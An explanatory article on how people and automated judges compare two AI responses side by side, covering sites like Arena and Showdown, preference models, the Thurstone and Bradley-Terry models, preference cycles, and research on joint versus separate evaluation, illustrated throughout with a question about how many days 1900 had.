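# Comparing two AI responses side by side, and what the comparison shows about quality

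## How a side-by-side comparison works

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt or conversation and says which is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these comparisons to judge writing that has no single correct answer, such as a letter of condolence or a holiday plan. They also use the choices to train new models. Websites combine millions of these choices into public rankings.

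Choosing the better of two texts is easier than grading one. In *Chatbot Arena*, a paper about a much-cited public voting site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked users only which of two responses was better, because they could hardly hold so many people to one grading scale.

Suppose someone asks how many days the year 1900 had. Response A is long, with a heading, a bulleted explanation of leap years and important words in bold, and it gives the wrong answer, 366. Response B is correct and reads, in full, "The year 1900 had 365 days. It was not a leap year." In the Gregorian calendar, every fourth year is a leap year, except that a year ending in two zeros is one only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A wrong choice between these responses is easy to spot because anyone can look up the answer, but most pairs are much harder to judge.

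### One comparison, step by step

The display starts with the context, which is the prompt or conversation that both responses answer. The context can be a single line, as in the 1900 question, or a long exchange in which the two responses are alternatives for the latest turn.

The voter then sees two responses, usually from two different models. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, the average response was 269 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an average pair gave the voter more than 500 tokens to read.

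The question put to raters (the people who choose, paid or volunteer) is often vague. Arena's *How It Works*, the instructions on the site that Chiang and colleagues founded, tells voters to decide which answer best fits their needs. That wording doesn't specify whether to judge the 1900 pair on accuracy, thoroughness or pleasant layout.

The rater answers by clicking. The simplest displays offer only "first" and "second". Many add an option for no preference, and some let the rater say whether both responses are good or both are bad.

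The click becomes a preference label, the recorded outcome of one comparison. LMArena (2025), since renamed Arena, released a dataset of about 140,000 conversations with such labels. Each row holds the conversation, the names of the two models, some counts of length and formatting, and a "winner" field with one of four values: model A, model B, tie, or both bad. None of the fields LMArena describes holds the voter's reason. The "winner" entry would be the same whether the voter chose response A because it seemed more thorough or because they believed in the 366 days.

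Some displays add a last step and reveal which models wrote the two responses.

### Paid raters and developers' tools

Training a model on people's choices takes many choices, which companies pay for. LMSYS (2023), the research group that started Arena, repeated an outside estimate that Meta spent about 8 million (presumably dollars) on preference data for a single model, Llama 2.

A paid rater typically works through a queue of contexts that other people wrote. The screen can be as simple as a prompt with two answers below it, as in *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison*, a template for the widely used data-labeling program Label Studio. The rater clicks an answer to select it, and it turns green. The template has no button for a tie. Its sample question is about the capital of France, and the two answers are Paris and London.

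Paid work also leaves the judging to a small number of people. Chiang and colleagues report that the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's HH dataset came from 143 people, an average of roughly 2,400 each. The 243,329 votes on their own site came from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Developers who want to compare models for their own purposes can set up a private version of this comparison. In a tool that NVIDIA documents, annotators see outputs from two randomly selected models with the names hidden. They choose on a five-step scale that runs from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B", or they mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. NVIDIA advises developers to use another method when they have a correct answer to check against and a metric that measures it. By that advice, the 1900 question should go to a program that looks for "365" rather than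 to a human rater. Sites that let people type whatever they like still receive such questions.

### Arena

Arena is the best-known site of that sort. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collective LMSYS launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it moved to its own website in 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By 2025 it was called LMArena, and that year it announced that it would become a company. It has been called Arena since January 2026. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes in its first nine months or so; by June 2026 Arena claimed more than 82 million votes and over ten million users a month. Voters don't pay to use the site and aren't paid for their votes. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories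 it works with, so some of its clients make the models that it ranks.

The user types any prompt, and the site draws two models, hides their names and shows both responses. A user who cannot decide after the first exchange can keep chatting with the same pair. The screen that Chiang and colleagues described had buttons for choosing either model, "tie" or "both are bad", and LMArena's 2025 dataset still records all four outcomes. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated on 22 September 2026, describes the same sequence, with the models' names shown after the vote, but does not list the buttons.

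Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", which would remove conversations where a user asks a model who made it. Arena has a separate mode called "Side by Side", in which users pick two models by name. Votes there go into research data but do not affect the public ranking. In the anonymous mode, voters may also see unreleased models under codenames, such as "Nano-Banana", which was later revealed to be Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

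After a vote, the user can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models. According to LMArena, both receive the winning response as part of their context. So if a user picks response A, the next two models both receive its claim that 1900 had 366 days. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the earlier response from its own side of the screen. About 70 per cent of the votes in LMArena's data were the first in their session, so about 30 per cent came after an earlier vote. The inherited response may affect these later votes. When LMArena included them, the scores of all Gemini models fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Gemini models also did better in later rounds if the response they inherited came from another Gemini model.

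In a 2025 post introducing its site to newcomers, LMArena argues that unpaid votes are of high quality because voters are genuinely interested in their own prompts. This is reasonable for a birthday poem, since nobody knows better than the person who asked for it whether it will do. The argument is weaker for a calendar question about the year 1900, because someone who asks it out of genuine interest quite possibly doesn't know the answer.

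### Showdown

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, collects votes through a chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how registered users talk to whichever model they like, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison of two responses. Users can decline only before any response appears, so that they cannot skip a pair because of what they see in it.

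A user who accepts gets two responses to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from another model that the system selects. The system shows both responses at the same time and hides the models' names. The user can choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". The names then appear. If the user preferred one response, the conversation continues from it, and the application encourages the user to switch to the model that wrote it. If the user chose "both good" or "both bad", the conversation continues from the response of the model already in use.

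Showdown's users compare responses while doing something they were already doing, whereas visitors to Arena have come to a site for comparing models. About 60 per cent of Showdown's users took part in three comparisons or fewer. The users are hardly representative of the public, since 88.6 per cent had a college degree and the median age was 31.

Scale AI later extended the system to speech, where keeping the models anonymous is harder because users would recognise the voice they had been talking to. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the familiar model a new voice for the comparison. After users vote in a spoken comparison, it also asks them whether the losing model misheard, answered poorly or sounded worse. Their answers help diagnose the models but do not affect the ranking.

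Two systems can score the same vote differently. Gosai and colleagues count "both bad" as a tie, worth half a point to each side. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the Arena votes for researchers, also scores a tie as half a point but scores "both bad" as zero, the same as a loss.

### Preference models and AI judges

Human choices are slow to collect, and two kinds of automated substitute have grown up around them.

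A preference model, also called a reward model, takes a context and one response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have already judged. The model scores both responses in a pair, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would choose the first. Training then adjusts the preference model to move this probability closer to the rater's choice. After training on enough pairs, the model can score responses that no person has read.

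Developers then use those scores to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Raters don't judge these new responses, so their judgement affects the chatbot only through the scores. If enough raters had picked responses like response A, the preference model would tend to give high scores to long, well-formatted explanations, and training would make the chatbot more likely to produce them, whether or not they were correct.

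Arena also uses a preference model to rank new models when they come out. Its AutoEval system, which went live in July 2026, has each new model answer real prompts from the site. The preference model scores each answer against an existing one, and the system converts the difference into a fractional vote. Arena says that this gives a ranking in under an hour, while human votes take days.

An AI judge is a language model that receives the context, both responses and an instruction to say which is better. It needs no training on preference labels. A developer writes the instruction in ordinary language and can change the criterion by editing a sentence, for example to make the judge check the facts first. The judge's verdict, the choice it reports, often comes with written reasons, unlike a bare score. Arena reports that its preference model for text predicts people's choices 8 to 10 per cent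 more accurately than judges built on GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Arena was measuring its own product, and it measured agreement with voters, so a preference model gets credit for correctly predicting a vote even when the voter chose a wrong answer.

### Who sees what

The rater reads both responses in full and sees no score when choosing between them. On Arena or Showdown, the rater learns the models' names after choosing.

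A developer who relies on automated verdicts sees the verdict before the responses. It might be "A", perhaps with two scores, a probability, or a paragraph praising A's clear explanation of leap years. The developer can open the responses, but there may be thousands of pairs, and the reason for automating the work was to avoid reading them all.

A ranking doesn't include the responses that people compared. Scale AI's Showdown table, for example, has columns for rank, model, number of votes and score. In one edition, GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash share first place, with about 8,500 and 8,400 votes. The table doesn't show what people asked or how often the winning response was false. A vote for a false response would count as one win for its model, just as a vote for a correct one would. Arena began to rank models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by preference in July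 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*.

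## What one choice tells about quality

Suppose a rater compares the two answers about the year 1900 and picks response A, the long one that gives 366 days, so the preference label is "A". Anyone who concludes from this label that A is the better response is making four assumptions, any of which can be false: that the rater could tell the responses apart, judged the quality in question, could check it, and would choose the same way again.

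### From "A was chosen" to "A is better"

One of the two responses about 1900 has a heading and bullets, and the other is two sentences long. The difference that matters is a single digit. A rater who skims may notice the layout but miss that the two answers contradict each other.

In many pairs, the two answers don't differ in correctness. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, had five AI judges compare answers to benchmark questions with known solutions. In about 60 per cent of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. The judges still picked winners in these pairs, relying on superficial cues. One such cue was repetitive text, which cut the probability that a judge preferred an answer from 0.81 to 0.29. This effect disappeared when only one answer was correct. Human raters may well use other cues, but they too must decide on something other than correctness when both answers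 are equally right or wrong.

A rater can also notice every difference and choose based on a quality that the person reading the label didn't have in mind. Picking A because it is easy to scan is a sensible choice about layout, but it isn't evidence about how well A handles leap years. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) studied which qualities predict human preferences between long answers. They used automated tools to score about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine qualities, then fitted a formula that weights the differences in scores to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence got a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factual accuracy 0.05.

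The small weight on accuracy does not show that people hardly care about facts. The automated accuracy scores may be wrong, and about 70 per cent of the pairs came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people do not see two answers side by side. Accuracy would also get a small weight if the paired answers were usually about equally accurate. Still, the result does not support treating a preference as a judgement of accuracy.

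Even a rater who tries hard to judge accuracy can still choose wrongly. Someone who knows only that every fourth year is a leap year will divide 1900 by 4, get exactly 475, and conclude that A is right. A's explanation of leap years reinforces the mistake because it agrees with what they already believe. This rater has noticed the contradiction, has judged the right quality, and would choose A again tomorrow. Other people who know only that part of the rule would also vote for 366, so collecting more of their votes wouldn't correct the error.

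Raters seem to agree more when they have something definite to check. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-made graphic designs on separate criteria. The designers agreed most about whether the text the prompt asked for was present and correct (average rank correlation 0.22) and least about colour harmony (0.10). A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 is what random rankings would give. Both figures are low, and the designers were judging images rather than prose.

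Whether the rater would choose the same way again depends on why they chose. A rater who knows the full leap-year rule will presumably pick B every time, but one who is torn between A's thoroughness and B's brevity might pick A one day and B the next.

For an automated judge it is easy to test something close to this. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports on a judge called JEV that compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. Among the verdicts in which JEV had least confidence, swapping the order changed the winner in 37 per cent of pairs. The winner changed in 11 per cent of pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, and in none where the probability was above 0.95. A bare verdict of "A" could come from any of these groups. (Swapping is a somewhat harsher test than plain repetition, since the position of a response can itself affect the choice.)

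### Preferred, better, correct and good

People use a click on A to support several different claims. The label records that the rater preferred A in this comparison, which is true unless they misclicked.

The rater's preference for A doesn't by itself show that A is better for them. If they asked about 1900 to work out a year's interest on an old loan, A will give them the wrong sum, however much they liked reading it. They would presumably have chosen B had they known. With a birthday poem, the one the rater prefers and the one that is better for them are nearly always the same, because their liking the poem is most of what makes it good for them.

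If response A is better in general, other raters should at least tend to prefer it. One rater's choice is weak evidence that they would. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the five designers split three to two on 47 per cent of pairs and were unanimous on 17 per cent. If they had chosen at random, they would have split three to two on about 62 per cent of pairs and been unanimous on about 6 per cent. So one designer's choice helped predict what the others would choose, but only a little.

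A much older example shows that a combined result can badly misrepresent the preferences of individual judges. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), the statistician Ralph Bradley reprints data from two judges who tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet appeared in ten of a judge's comparisons. The first judge chose the first diet once, and the second judge chose it seven times. When their choices are pooled, the three diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which makes them look roughly equal even though neither judge found them so.

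That A is good doesn't follow from any of this, because A may have won only by being less bad than B.

Being preferred doesn't make an answer correct, since votes can't change a fact such as the number of days in 1900. But preference and correctness often go together. When Remeli and Hardt ranked models by their AI judges' choices, the ranking was close to one based on accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.79 across five benchmarks. That is good evidence that many verdicts together can show which models are more accurate, at least when the judges are AI systems and the questions have definite answers. It doesn't show that the winner of a particular pair is correct, because in some of those pairs both answers were wrong.

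### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea of measuring quality through comparisons in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. His examples included handwriting and children's drawings, whose quality no instrument can measure.

Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer gives different judgements of the same pair on different occasions. He explained this by supposing that each look at a specimen produces an impression of how excellent it is, and that this impression fluctuates around a most common value. The observer picks specimen 1 whenever their impression of it, at that moment, is higher than their impression of specimen 2. If the two specimens are far apart in excellence, this happens almost every time. If they are close, the fluctuations often reverse the order. The proportion of choices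 therefore indicates how far apart the specimens are:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale. x₁₂ is the proportion of choices for specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The two σ terms measure how much impressions of each specimen vary. The correlation r measures how much the two impressions vary together, as when an observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens.

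The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, which reduces the equation to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂. If an observer picks response A in 69 of 100 comparisons, x₁₂ is about 0.50, and A is about 0.70 units above B, where one unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. Thurstone cautioned against assuming equal fluctuations without testing for them.

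Thurstone's method needs much more than a single click. His first requirement was to specify which attribute the observer is to judge, and a vague request for the "better" response does not specify one. A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he wrote that the law applies ideally when one observer judges each pair several hundred times. One click gives a proportion of either 100 per cent or zero, and x₁₂ is infinite for those values, so the equation yields no distance.

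Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the same point about modern preference labels. If a person chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, the choices don't show which preference is stronger. The researchers try to recover the strength from other signals, such as response time, because faster answers often go with stronger preferences. In simulations, their method matched the standard one with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Response times also depend on how fast a person works and how hard the task is, so the method compares them only within groups of similar judgements.

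In most collections of preference labels, many people each judge a pair once, instead of one person judging it repeatedly. Thurstone allowed this substitution, but as an extra assumption. He thought it was safe for handwriting as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. The two pork tasters were split in this way.

### The Bradley-Terry model

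Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952, and rankings of chatbots and the training of preference models mostly rely on it. As Bradley restates it, each item has a positive "worth", written π, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's share of the total:

P(A chosen) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

An item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times out of four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929. Bradley notes that in practice the formula gives very similar results to Thurstone's Case V.

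Modern work usually replaces each worth with a score r, where π is the exponential of r. The formula then becomes:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose response A has a score of 2.1 and response B a score of 1.3. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability that A is chosen is 1 divided by 1.45, or about 0.69. Scores of −5.0 and −5.8 also differ by 0.8, so they give the same probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the result. Chiang and colleagues could therefore set one model's score to zero when building their ranking.

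A probability of 0.69 also means that B, the lower-scoring response, wins 31 comparisons in 100. If someone knows that the gap is 0.8 but has no idea which response is ahead, one vote for A should raise their confidence that A is ahead from 50 to 69 per cent. Three independent votes for A would instead raise it to about 92 per cent. "Ahead" here means only that people are more likely to choose that response.

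### Why two bad responses still produce a winner

Suppose both responses about the number of days in 1900 are wrong. One gives 366 days in neat bullets, and the other reads "364 days". If the display offers only "first" and "second", the rater has to pick a wrong answer. The formula can't show that both are wrong either, because the two probabilities always add up to 1. Two equally bad responses each get a probability of 0.5, and so do two equally good ones.

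Judging whether a response is good, and not just better than another, requires an anchor, which is something whose quality is known from outside the comparisons. It could be a third response that an expert has checked and found just good enough to use. If this reference response scores −1.0 on the same scale as the responses at −5.0 and −5.8, even the stronger of those two would beat it in fewer than 2 comparisons out of 100. Adding 7.1 to all three scores would raise the reference to 6.1 and the others to 2.1 and 1.3 without changing any predicted choice. A response with a score of 2.1 can therefore still lose nearly every comparison with a barely adequate one.

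A "both are bad" button adds another kind of anchor, the rater's own minimum standard. Scoring that vote as a tie, as in Scale AI's voice comparisons, loses this standard because two dreadful responses then count the same as two equally matched excellent ones. A rater who believes the wrong answer, 366 days, also won't press the button for a pair that includes it. For a question like this one, the natural anchor is the correct answer, 365.

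### Preferences that go in a circle

Scores on a single scale also assume that preferences line up. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Real choices can break this rule, and a third response about 1900 shows how. Response C reads "365. Divisible by 100 but not by 400." Consider a rater who doesn't know the full leap-year rule:

- Between A and B, they choose A, which explains itself at length while B gives no rule.
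- Between B and C, they choose B, because C is curt and B is pleasant to read.
- Between C and A, they choose C, because it states the exception that A has missed.

Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, and no three scores can represent that cycle. On a single scale, the differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A always add up to zero, a condition that *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) states formally. In a cycle, all three would have to be positive. If each favourite wins 69 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. Someone reading the scores would think that raters had no preferences.

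The cycle arises because a different quality decides each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds artificial test data the same way, with responses that beat one another on different dimensions, such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Bradley had noticed a related pattern in food testing, where his model usually fitted well, but when it didn't, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

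Cycles can also arise in groups where every member is consistent, as the French philosopher Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies how likely such majority cycles are when individual rankings vary at random.

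Several teams have measured how often AI judges' choices form cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave two older judges responses from three models at a time, in both orders, and counted the instructions on which the verdicts were inconsistent. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers to factual questions. *JEV versus LLMs* checked all 82,160 triples among 80 responses and found 639 cycles.

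| AI judge | Triples that formed a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21 to 23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 to 8% | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| JEV | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |

Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to chance. The rates depend on the material as well as the judge, and the three tests used different material. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed about twice as many cycles when the three models were close in quality as when they were far apart. Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to the order in which the judge sees the responses.

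Not all inconsistency in choices is random error. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. If a model had one underlying order plus random noise, and it chose A over B and B over C 69 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 69 per cent of the time. (The Bradley-Terry model predicts 83 per cent.) The models violated this kind of rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. A mixture of several consistent orders often predicted the choices better than a single order, though one order was enough for some models and tasks. None of the tasks involved comparing chatbot responses.

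Fewer figures are available for human judges. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles within any one designer's released choices, but the designers kept comparing until they had settled on a ranking, which would tend to remove cycles. The majority choices of five designers formed cycles on 6 to 15 per cent of prompts, depending on the criterion, whereas random rankings would have produced them on 21 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because each prompt had four designs and therefore four possible triples. Zhu and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that the designers shared a weak common order rather than splitting into opposing camps.

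Cycles between individual responses matter less for a ranking of models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. The inconsistency still affected rankings that compared every model with one fixed baseline, which changed when the baseline changed. Comparing every model with every other gave a more stable order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often cyclic and uses the Bradley-Terry model anyway, as a smooth approximation. That seems fair for an overall ranking, but it is harder to defend for a particular trio of responses like the ones about 1900.

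### The case for relative judgement

The main argument for comparisons is that raters don't need a common grading scale. A strict rater might give 3 and 5 out of 10 to the two responses about 1900, while a lenient one might give them 7 and 9. Both would still choose the second response. This is why Arena asks its voters to choose a response rather than mark each one.

Unlike a single mark out of 10, a set of comparisons can also be checked for consistency. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allowed formal checks. The distances from A to B and from B to C predict how often people should choose A over C, and anyone can compare that prediction with the actual choices. Bradley ran a check of this sort on 372 choices between four versions of a food product and found no reason to doubt his model.

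Passing such a check shows that the choices fit one scale, but not what the scale measures. If every rater knew only the four-year rule and voted for whichever response gave 366 days, their choices could be perfectly consistent.

Raters comparing two responses don't need a common scale, but they still need a common idea of quality. Comparisons cancel out the difference between strict and lenient raters, because both are judging the same thing, but not the difference between a rater who values thoroughness and one who values brevity. Those two will choose different responses about 1900 even if both raters know how many days the year had and both responses give the correct number.

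## Judging two responses together or one at a time

A rater who sees only response A, the long answer that gives 366 days for the year 1900, has no sign that the number is in dispute. With response B next to it, the rater can see that the two answers contradict each other and has new grounds for judging A. In experiments with people and with AI judges, switching between judging options separately and judging them together sometimes reversed which option came out ahead.

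### Joint and separate evaluation

In joint evaluation, one person sees two options side by side. In separate evaluation, each person sees one option and knows nothing of the other. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, compared the two by asking 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who had to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. One group of students saw both candidates, and two further groups saw one candidate each. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

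| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The experienced candidate gained $6,400 when students saw the two candidates together, and the other candidate lost $1,500. The experienced candidate's $2,000 lead among those students could be due to chance, but the overall reversal was statistically clear.

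Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could say whether 70 KY programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 on average and of the program counts at 2.1. Students who saw only one candidate therefore judged mainly by the grade, while those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was far more than 10.

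Hsee tested this explanation by describing two CD players to 202 other students and giving only some of them the missing knowledge. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, where lower means better sound. The other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. Among students given only these descriptions, those who saw both players offered more for the better-sounding one, but the 20-disc model drew higher offers from those who saw only one player. The remaining students were also told that most players had ratings between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent, and they offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player or both.

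A comparison can also correct an obvious mistake. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

Some qualities of a chatbot's response are probably hard to judge without a comparison, as the number of KY programs was. A rater who reads one summary of a long report may not know whether four main points is a lot. If a second summary has seven, the rater learns that the first left something out.

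Comparison helps in this way only if people know whether a higher or lower value is better. Hsee and colleagues assume they do, as they would with program counts or distortion. With the 1900 question, the comparison doesn't show which number is right. A rater who doesn't look it up may judge by length instead, so the comparison might give length more weight and still leave the rater wrong about the calendar.

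### Distinction bias

People who compare options can also exaggerate the difference between them. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures together and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. The others saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Average happiness, all four figures seen | Average happiness, one figure seen |
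|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies to 240 added 5.2 points for students who saw all the figures but only 0.7 for students who saw one. Hsee and Zhang call this overestimate distinction bias. They expect it when two values differ only in degree, not when one is good and the other bad. Selling some books rather than none, for example, mattered a great deal to both groups. The bias also disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with grades from a professor, presumably because students know how they feel about a B without seeing an A next to it.

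*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments and reproduced the result for book sales. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

In another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments, some participants chose for strangers, which is closer to what a paid rater does. They could give other students a 15-gram chocolate to eat while writing about a failure in their lives, or a 5-gram chocolate to eat while writing about a success. They were told to pick whichever would make the recipients happiest, and they knew the recipients would never hear of the other option. About 65 per cent chose the larger chocolate and the writing about failure.

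On a scale from −4 to +4, students who wrote about a failure and got the larger chocolate averaged −0.71, and students who wrote about a success and got the smaller chocolate averaged 2.41. The choosers had expected the larger chocolate to please people more by 2.2 points, but the recipients enjoyed both sizes about equally. If anything, the choosers underestimated how much the writing task would matter.

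### The user who sees one response

A paid rater is in much the same position as those choosers, because the rater sees two responses while a user of the finished chatbot will usually see one. Suppose both responses correctly explain why 1900 had 365 days, but one gives five examples of leap years and the other gives three. A rater who sees them side by side will easily notice the difference and might choose based on it. A user who sees only one response would probably be equally content with either.

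This matters most when the rater has to trade one quality for another. A rater might prefer a recipe with ten variations to one with four, even though the longer recipe leaves out the oven temperature. A cook with only the longer recipe won't get much pleasure from the six extra variations but will need the temperature. The rater would then be repeating the mistake with the chocolates, giving up something that matters when experienced alone for something that matters mostly in a comparison.

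None of these experiments involved chatbots, so this is an inference from studies of chocolates and book sales. It is also limited because Hsee and Zhang measured happiness, and a response can do harm that its reader never notices. Someone who needs the figure for an old loan may be happy with response A. Developers who asked only whether people liked the single response they received would miss the mistake, whereas a side-by-side comparison would at least show someone that the two responses contradict each other.

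Chat users compare responses to some extent, because they remember earlier answers and may ask for another draft. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, and note that someone who judges options one after another may still recall the previous one. A rater who scores a hundred responses in an afternoon is therefore making some comparisons, even if the screen shows one response at a time.

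### Agreement between annotators

The best argument for comparisons is that people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories (landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds), with 50 paintings and five experts per category. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on composition, coloration and three other dimensions. The same experts compared pairs of paintings on those dimensions, with ties allowed.

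Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings into one ranking and their comparisons into another, then measured how well the experts' rankings matched. On Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the rankings from comparisons scored 0.795 and those from ratings scored 0.697. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. The gap tended to be larger for the more subjective dimensions, such as artistic conception.

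Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings, which could have given the comparisons an unfair advantage. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap remained when they used equal numbers of judgements.

They attribute the gap to experts using the rating scale differently. Differences in strictness alone can't explain it, because Kendall's W depends only on how each expert orders the paintings, and taking one point off every score doesn't change that order. A more likely reason is that five grades are too few for 50 paintings. An expert who gives nearly everything a 3 or a 4 leaves most of the paintings tied.

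The ratings were still useful because they supplied anchors, which comparisons lack. For anchors, Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They used two methods to turn comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 without them.

Comparing two responses may also take less time than rating one. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied 360 people who gave feedback to a program that kept producing new versions of a text summary or a photograph. With photographs, rating one version took longer than choosing between two. With summaries, they found no significant difference in time between people who chose between two versions and people who rated one.

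When two responses appear together, every rater sees the same differences, and the most noticeable one may sway them all. Higher agreement among raters therefore doesn't mean they are judging more correctly.

### Equal ratings but different choices

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of human judgements for training preference models. It contains both ratings and choices for the same pairs of responses. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could mark both responses as invalid but could not call a tie.

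The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that choosing between responses can separate them more finely than a five-point scale. That seems right in principle, since one response can be slightly better than another even if both deserve a 4.

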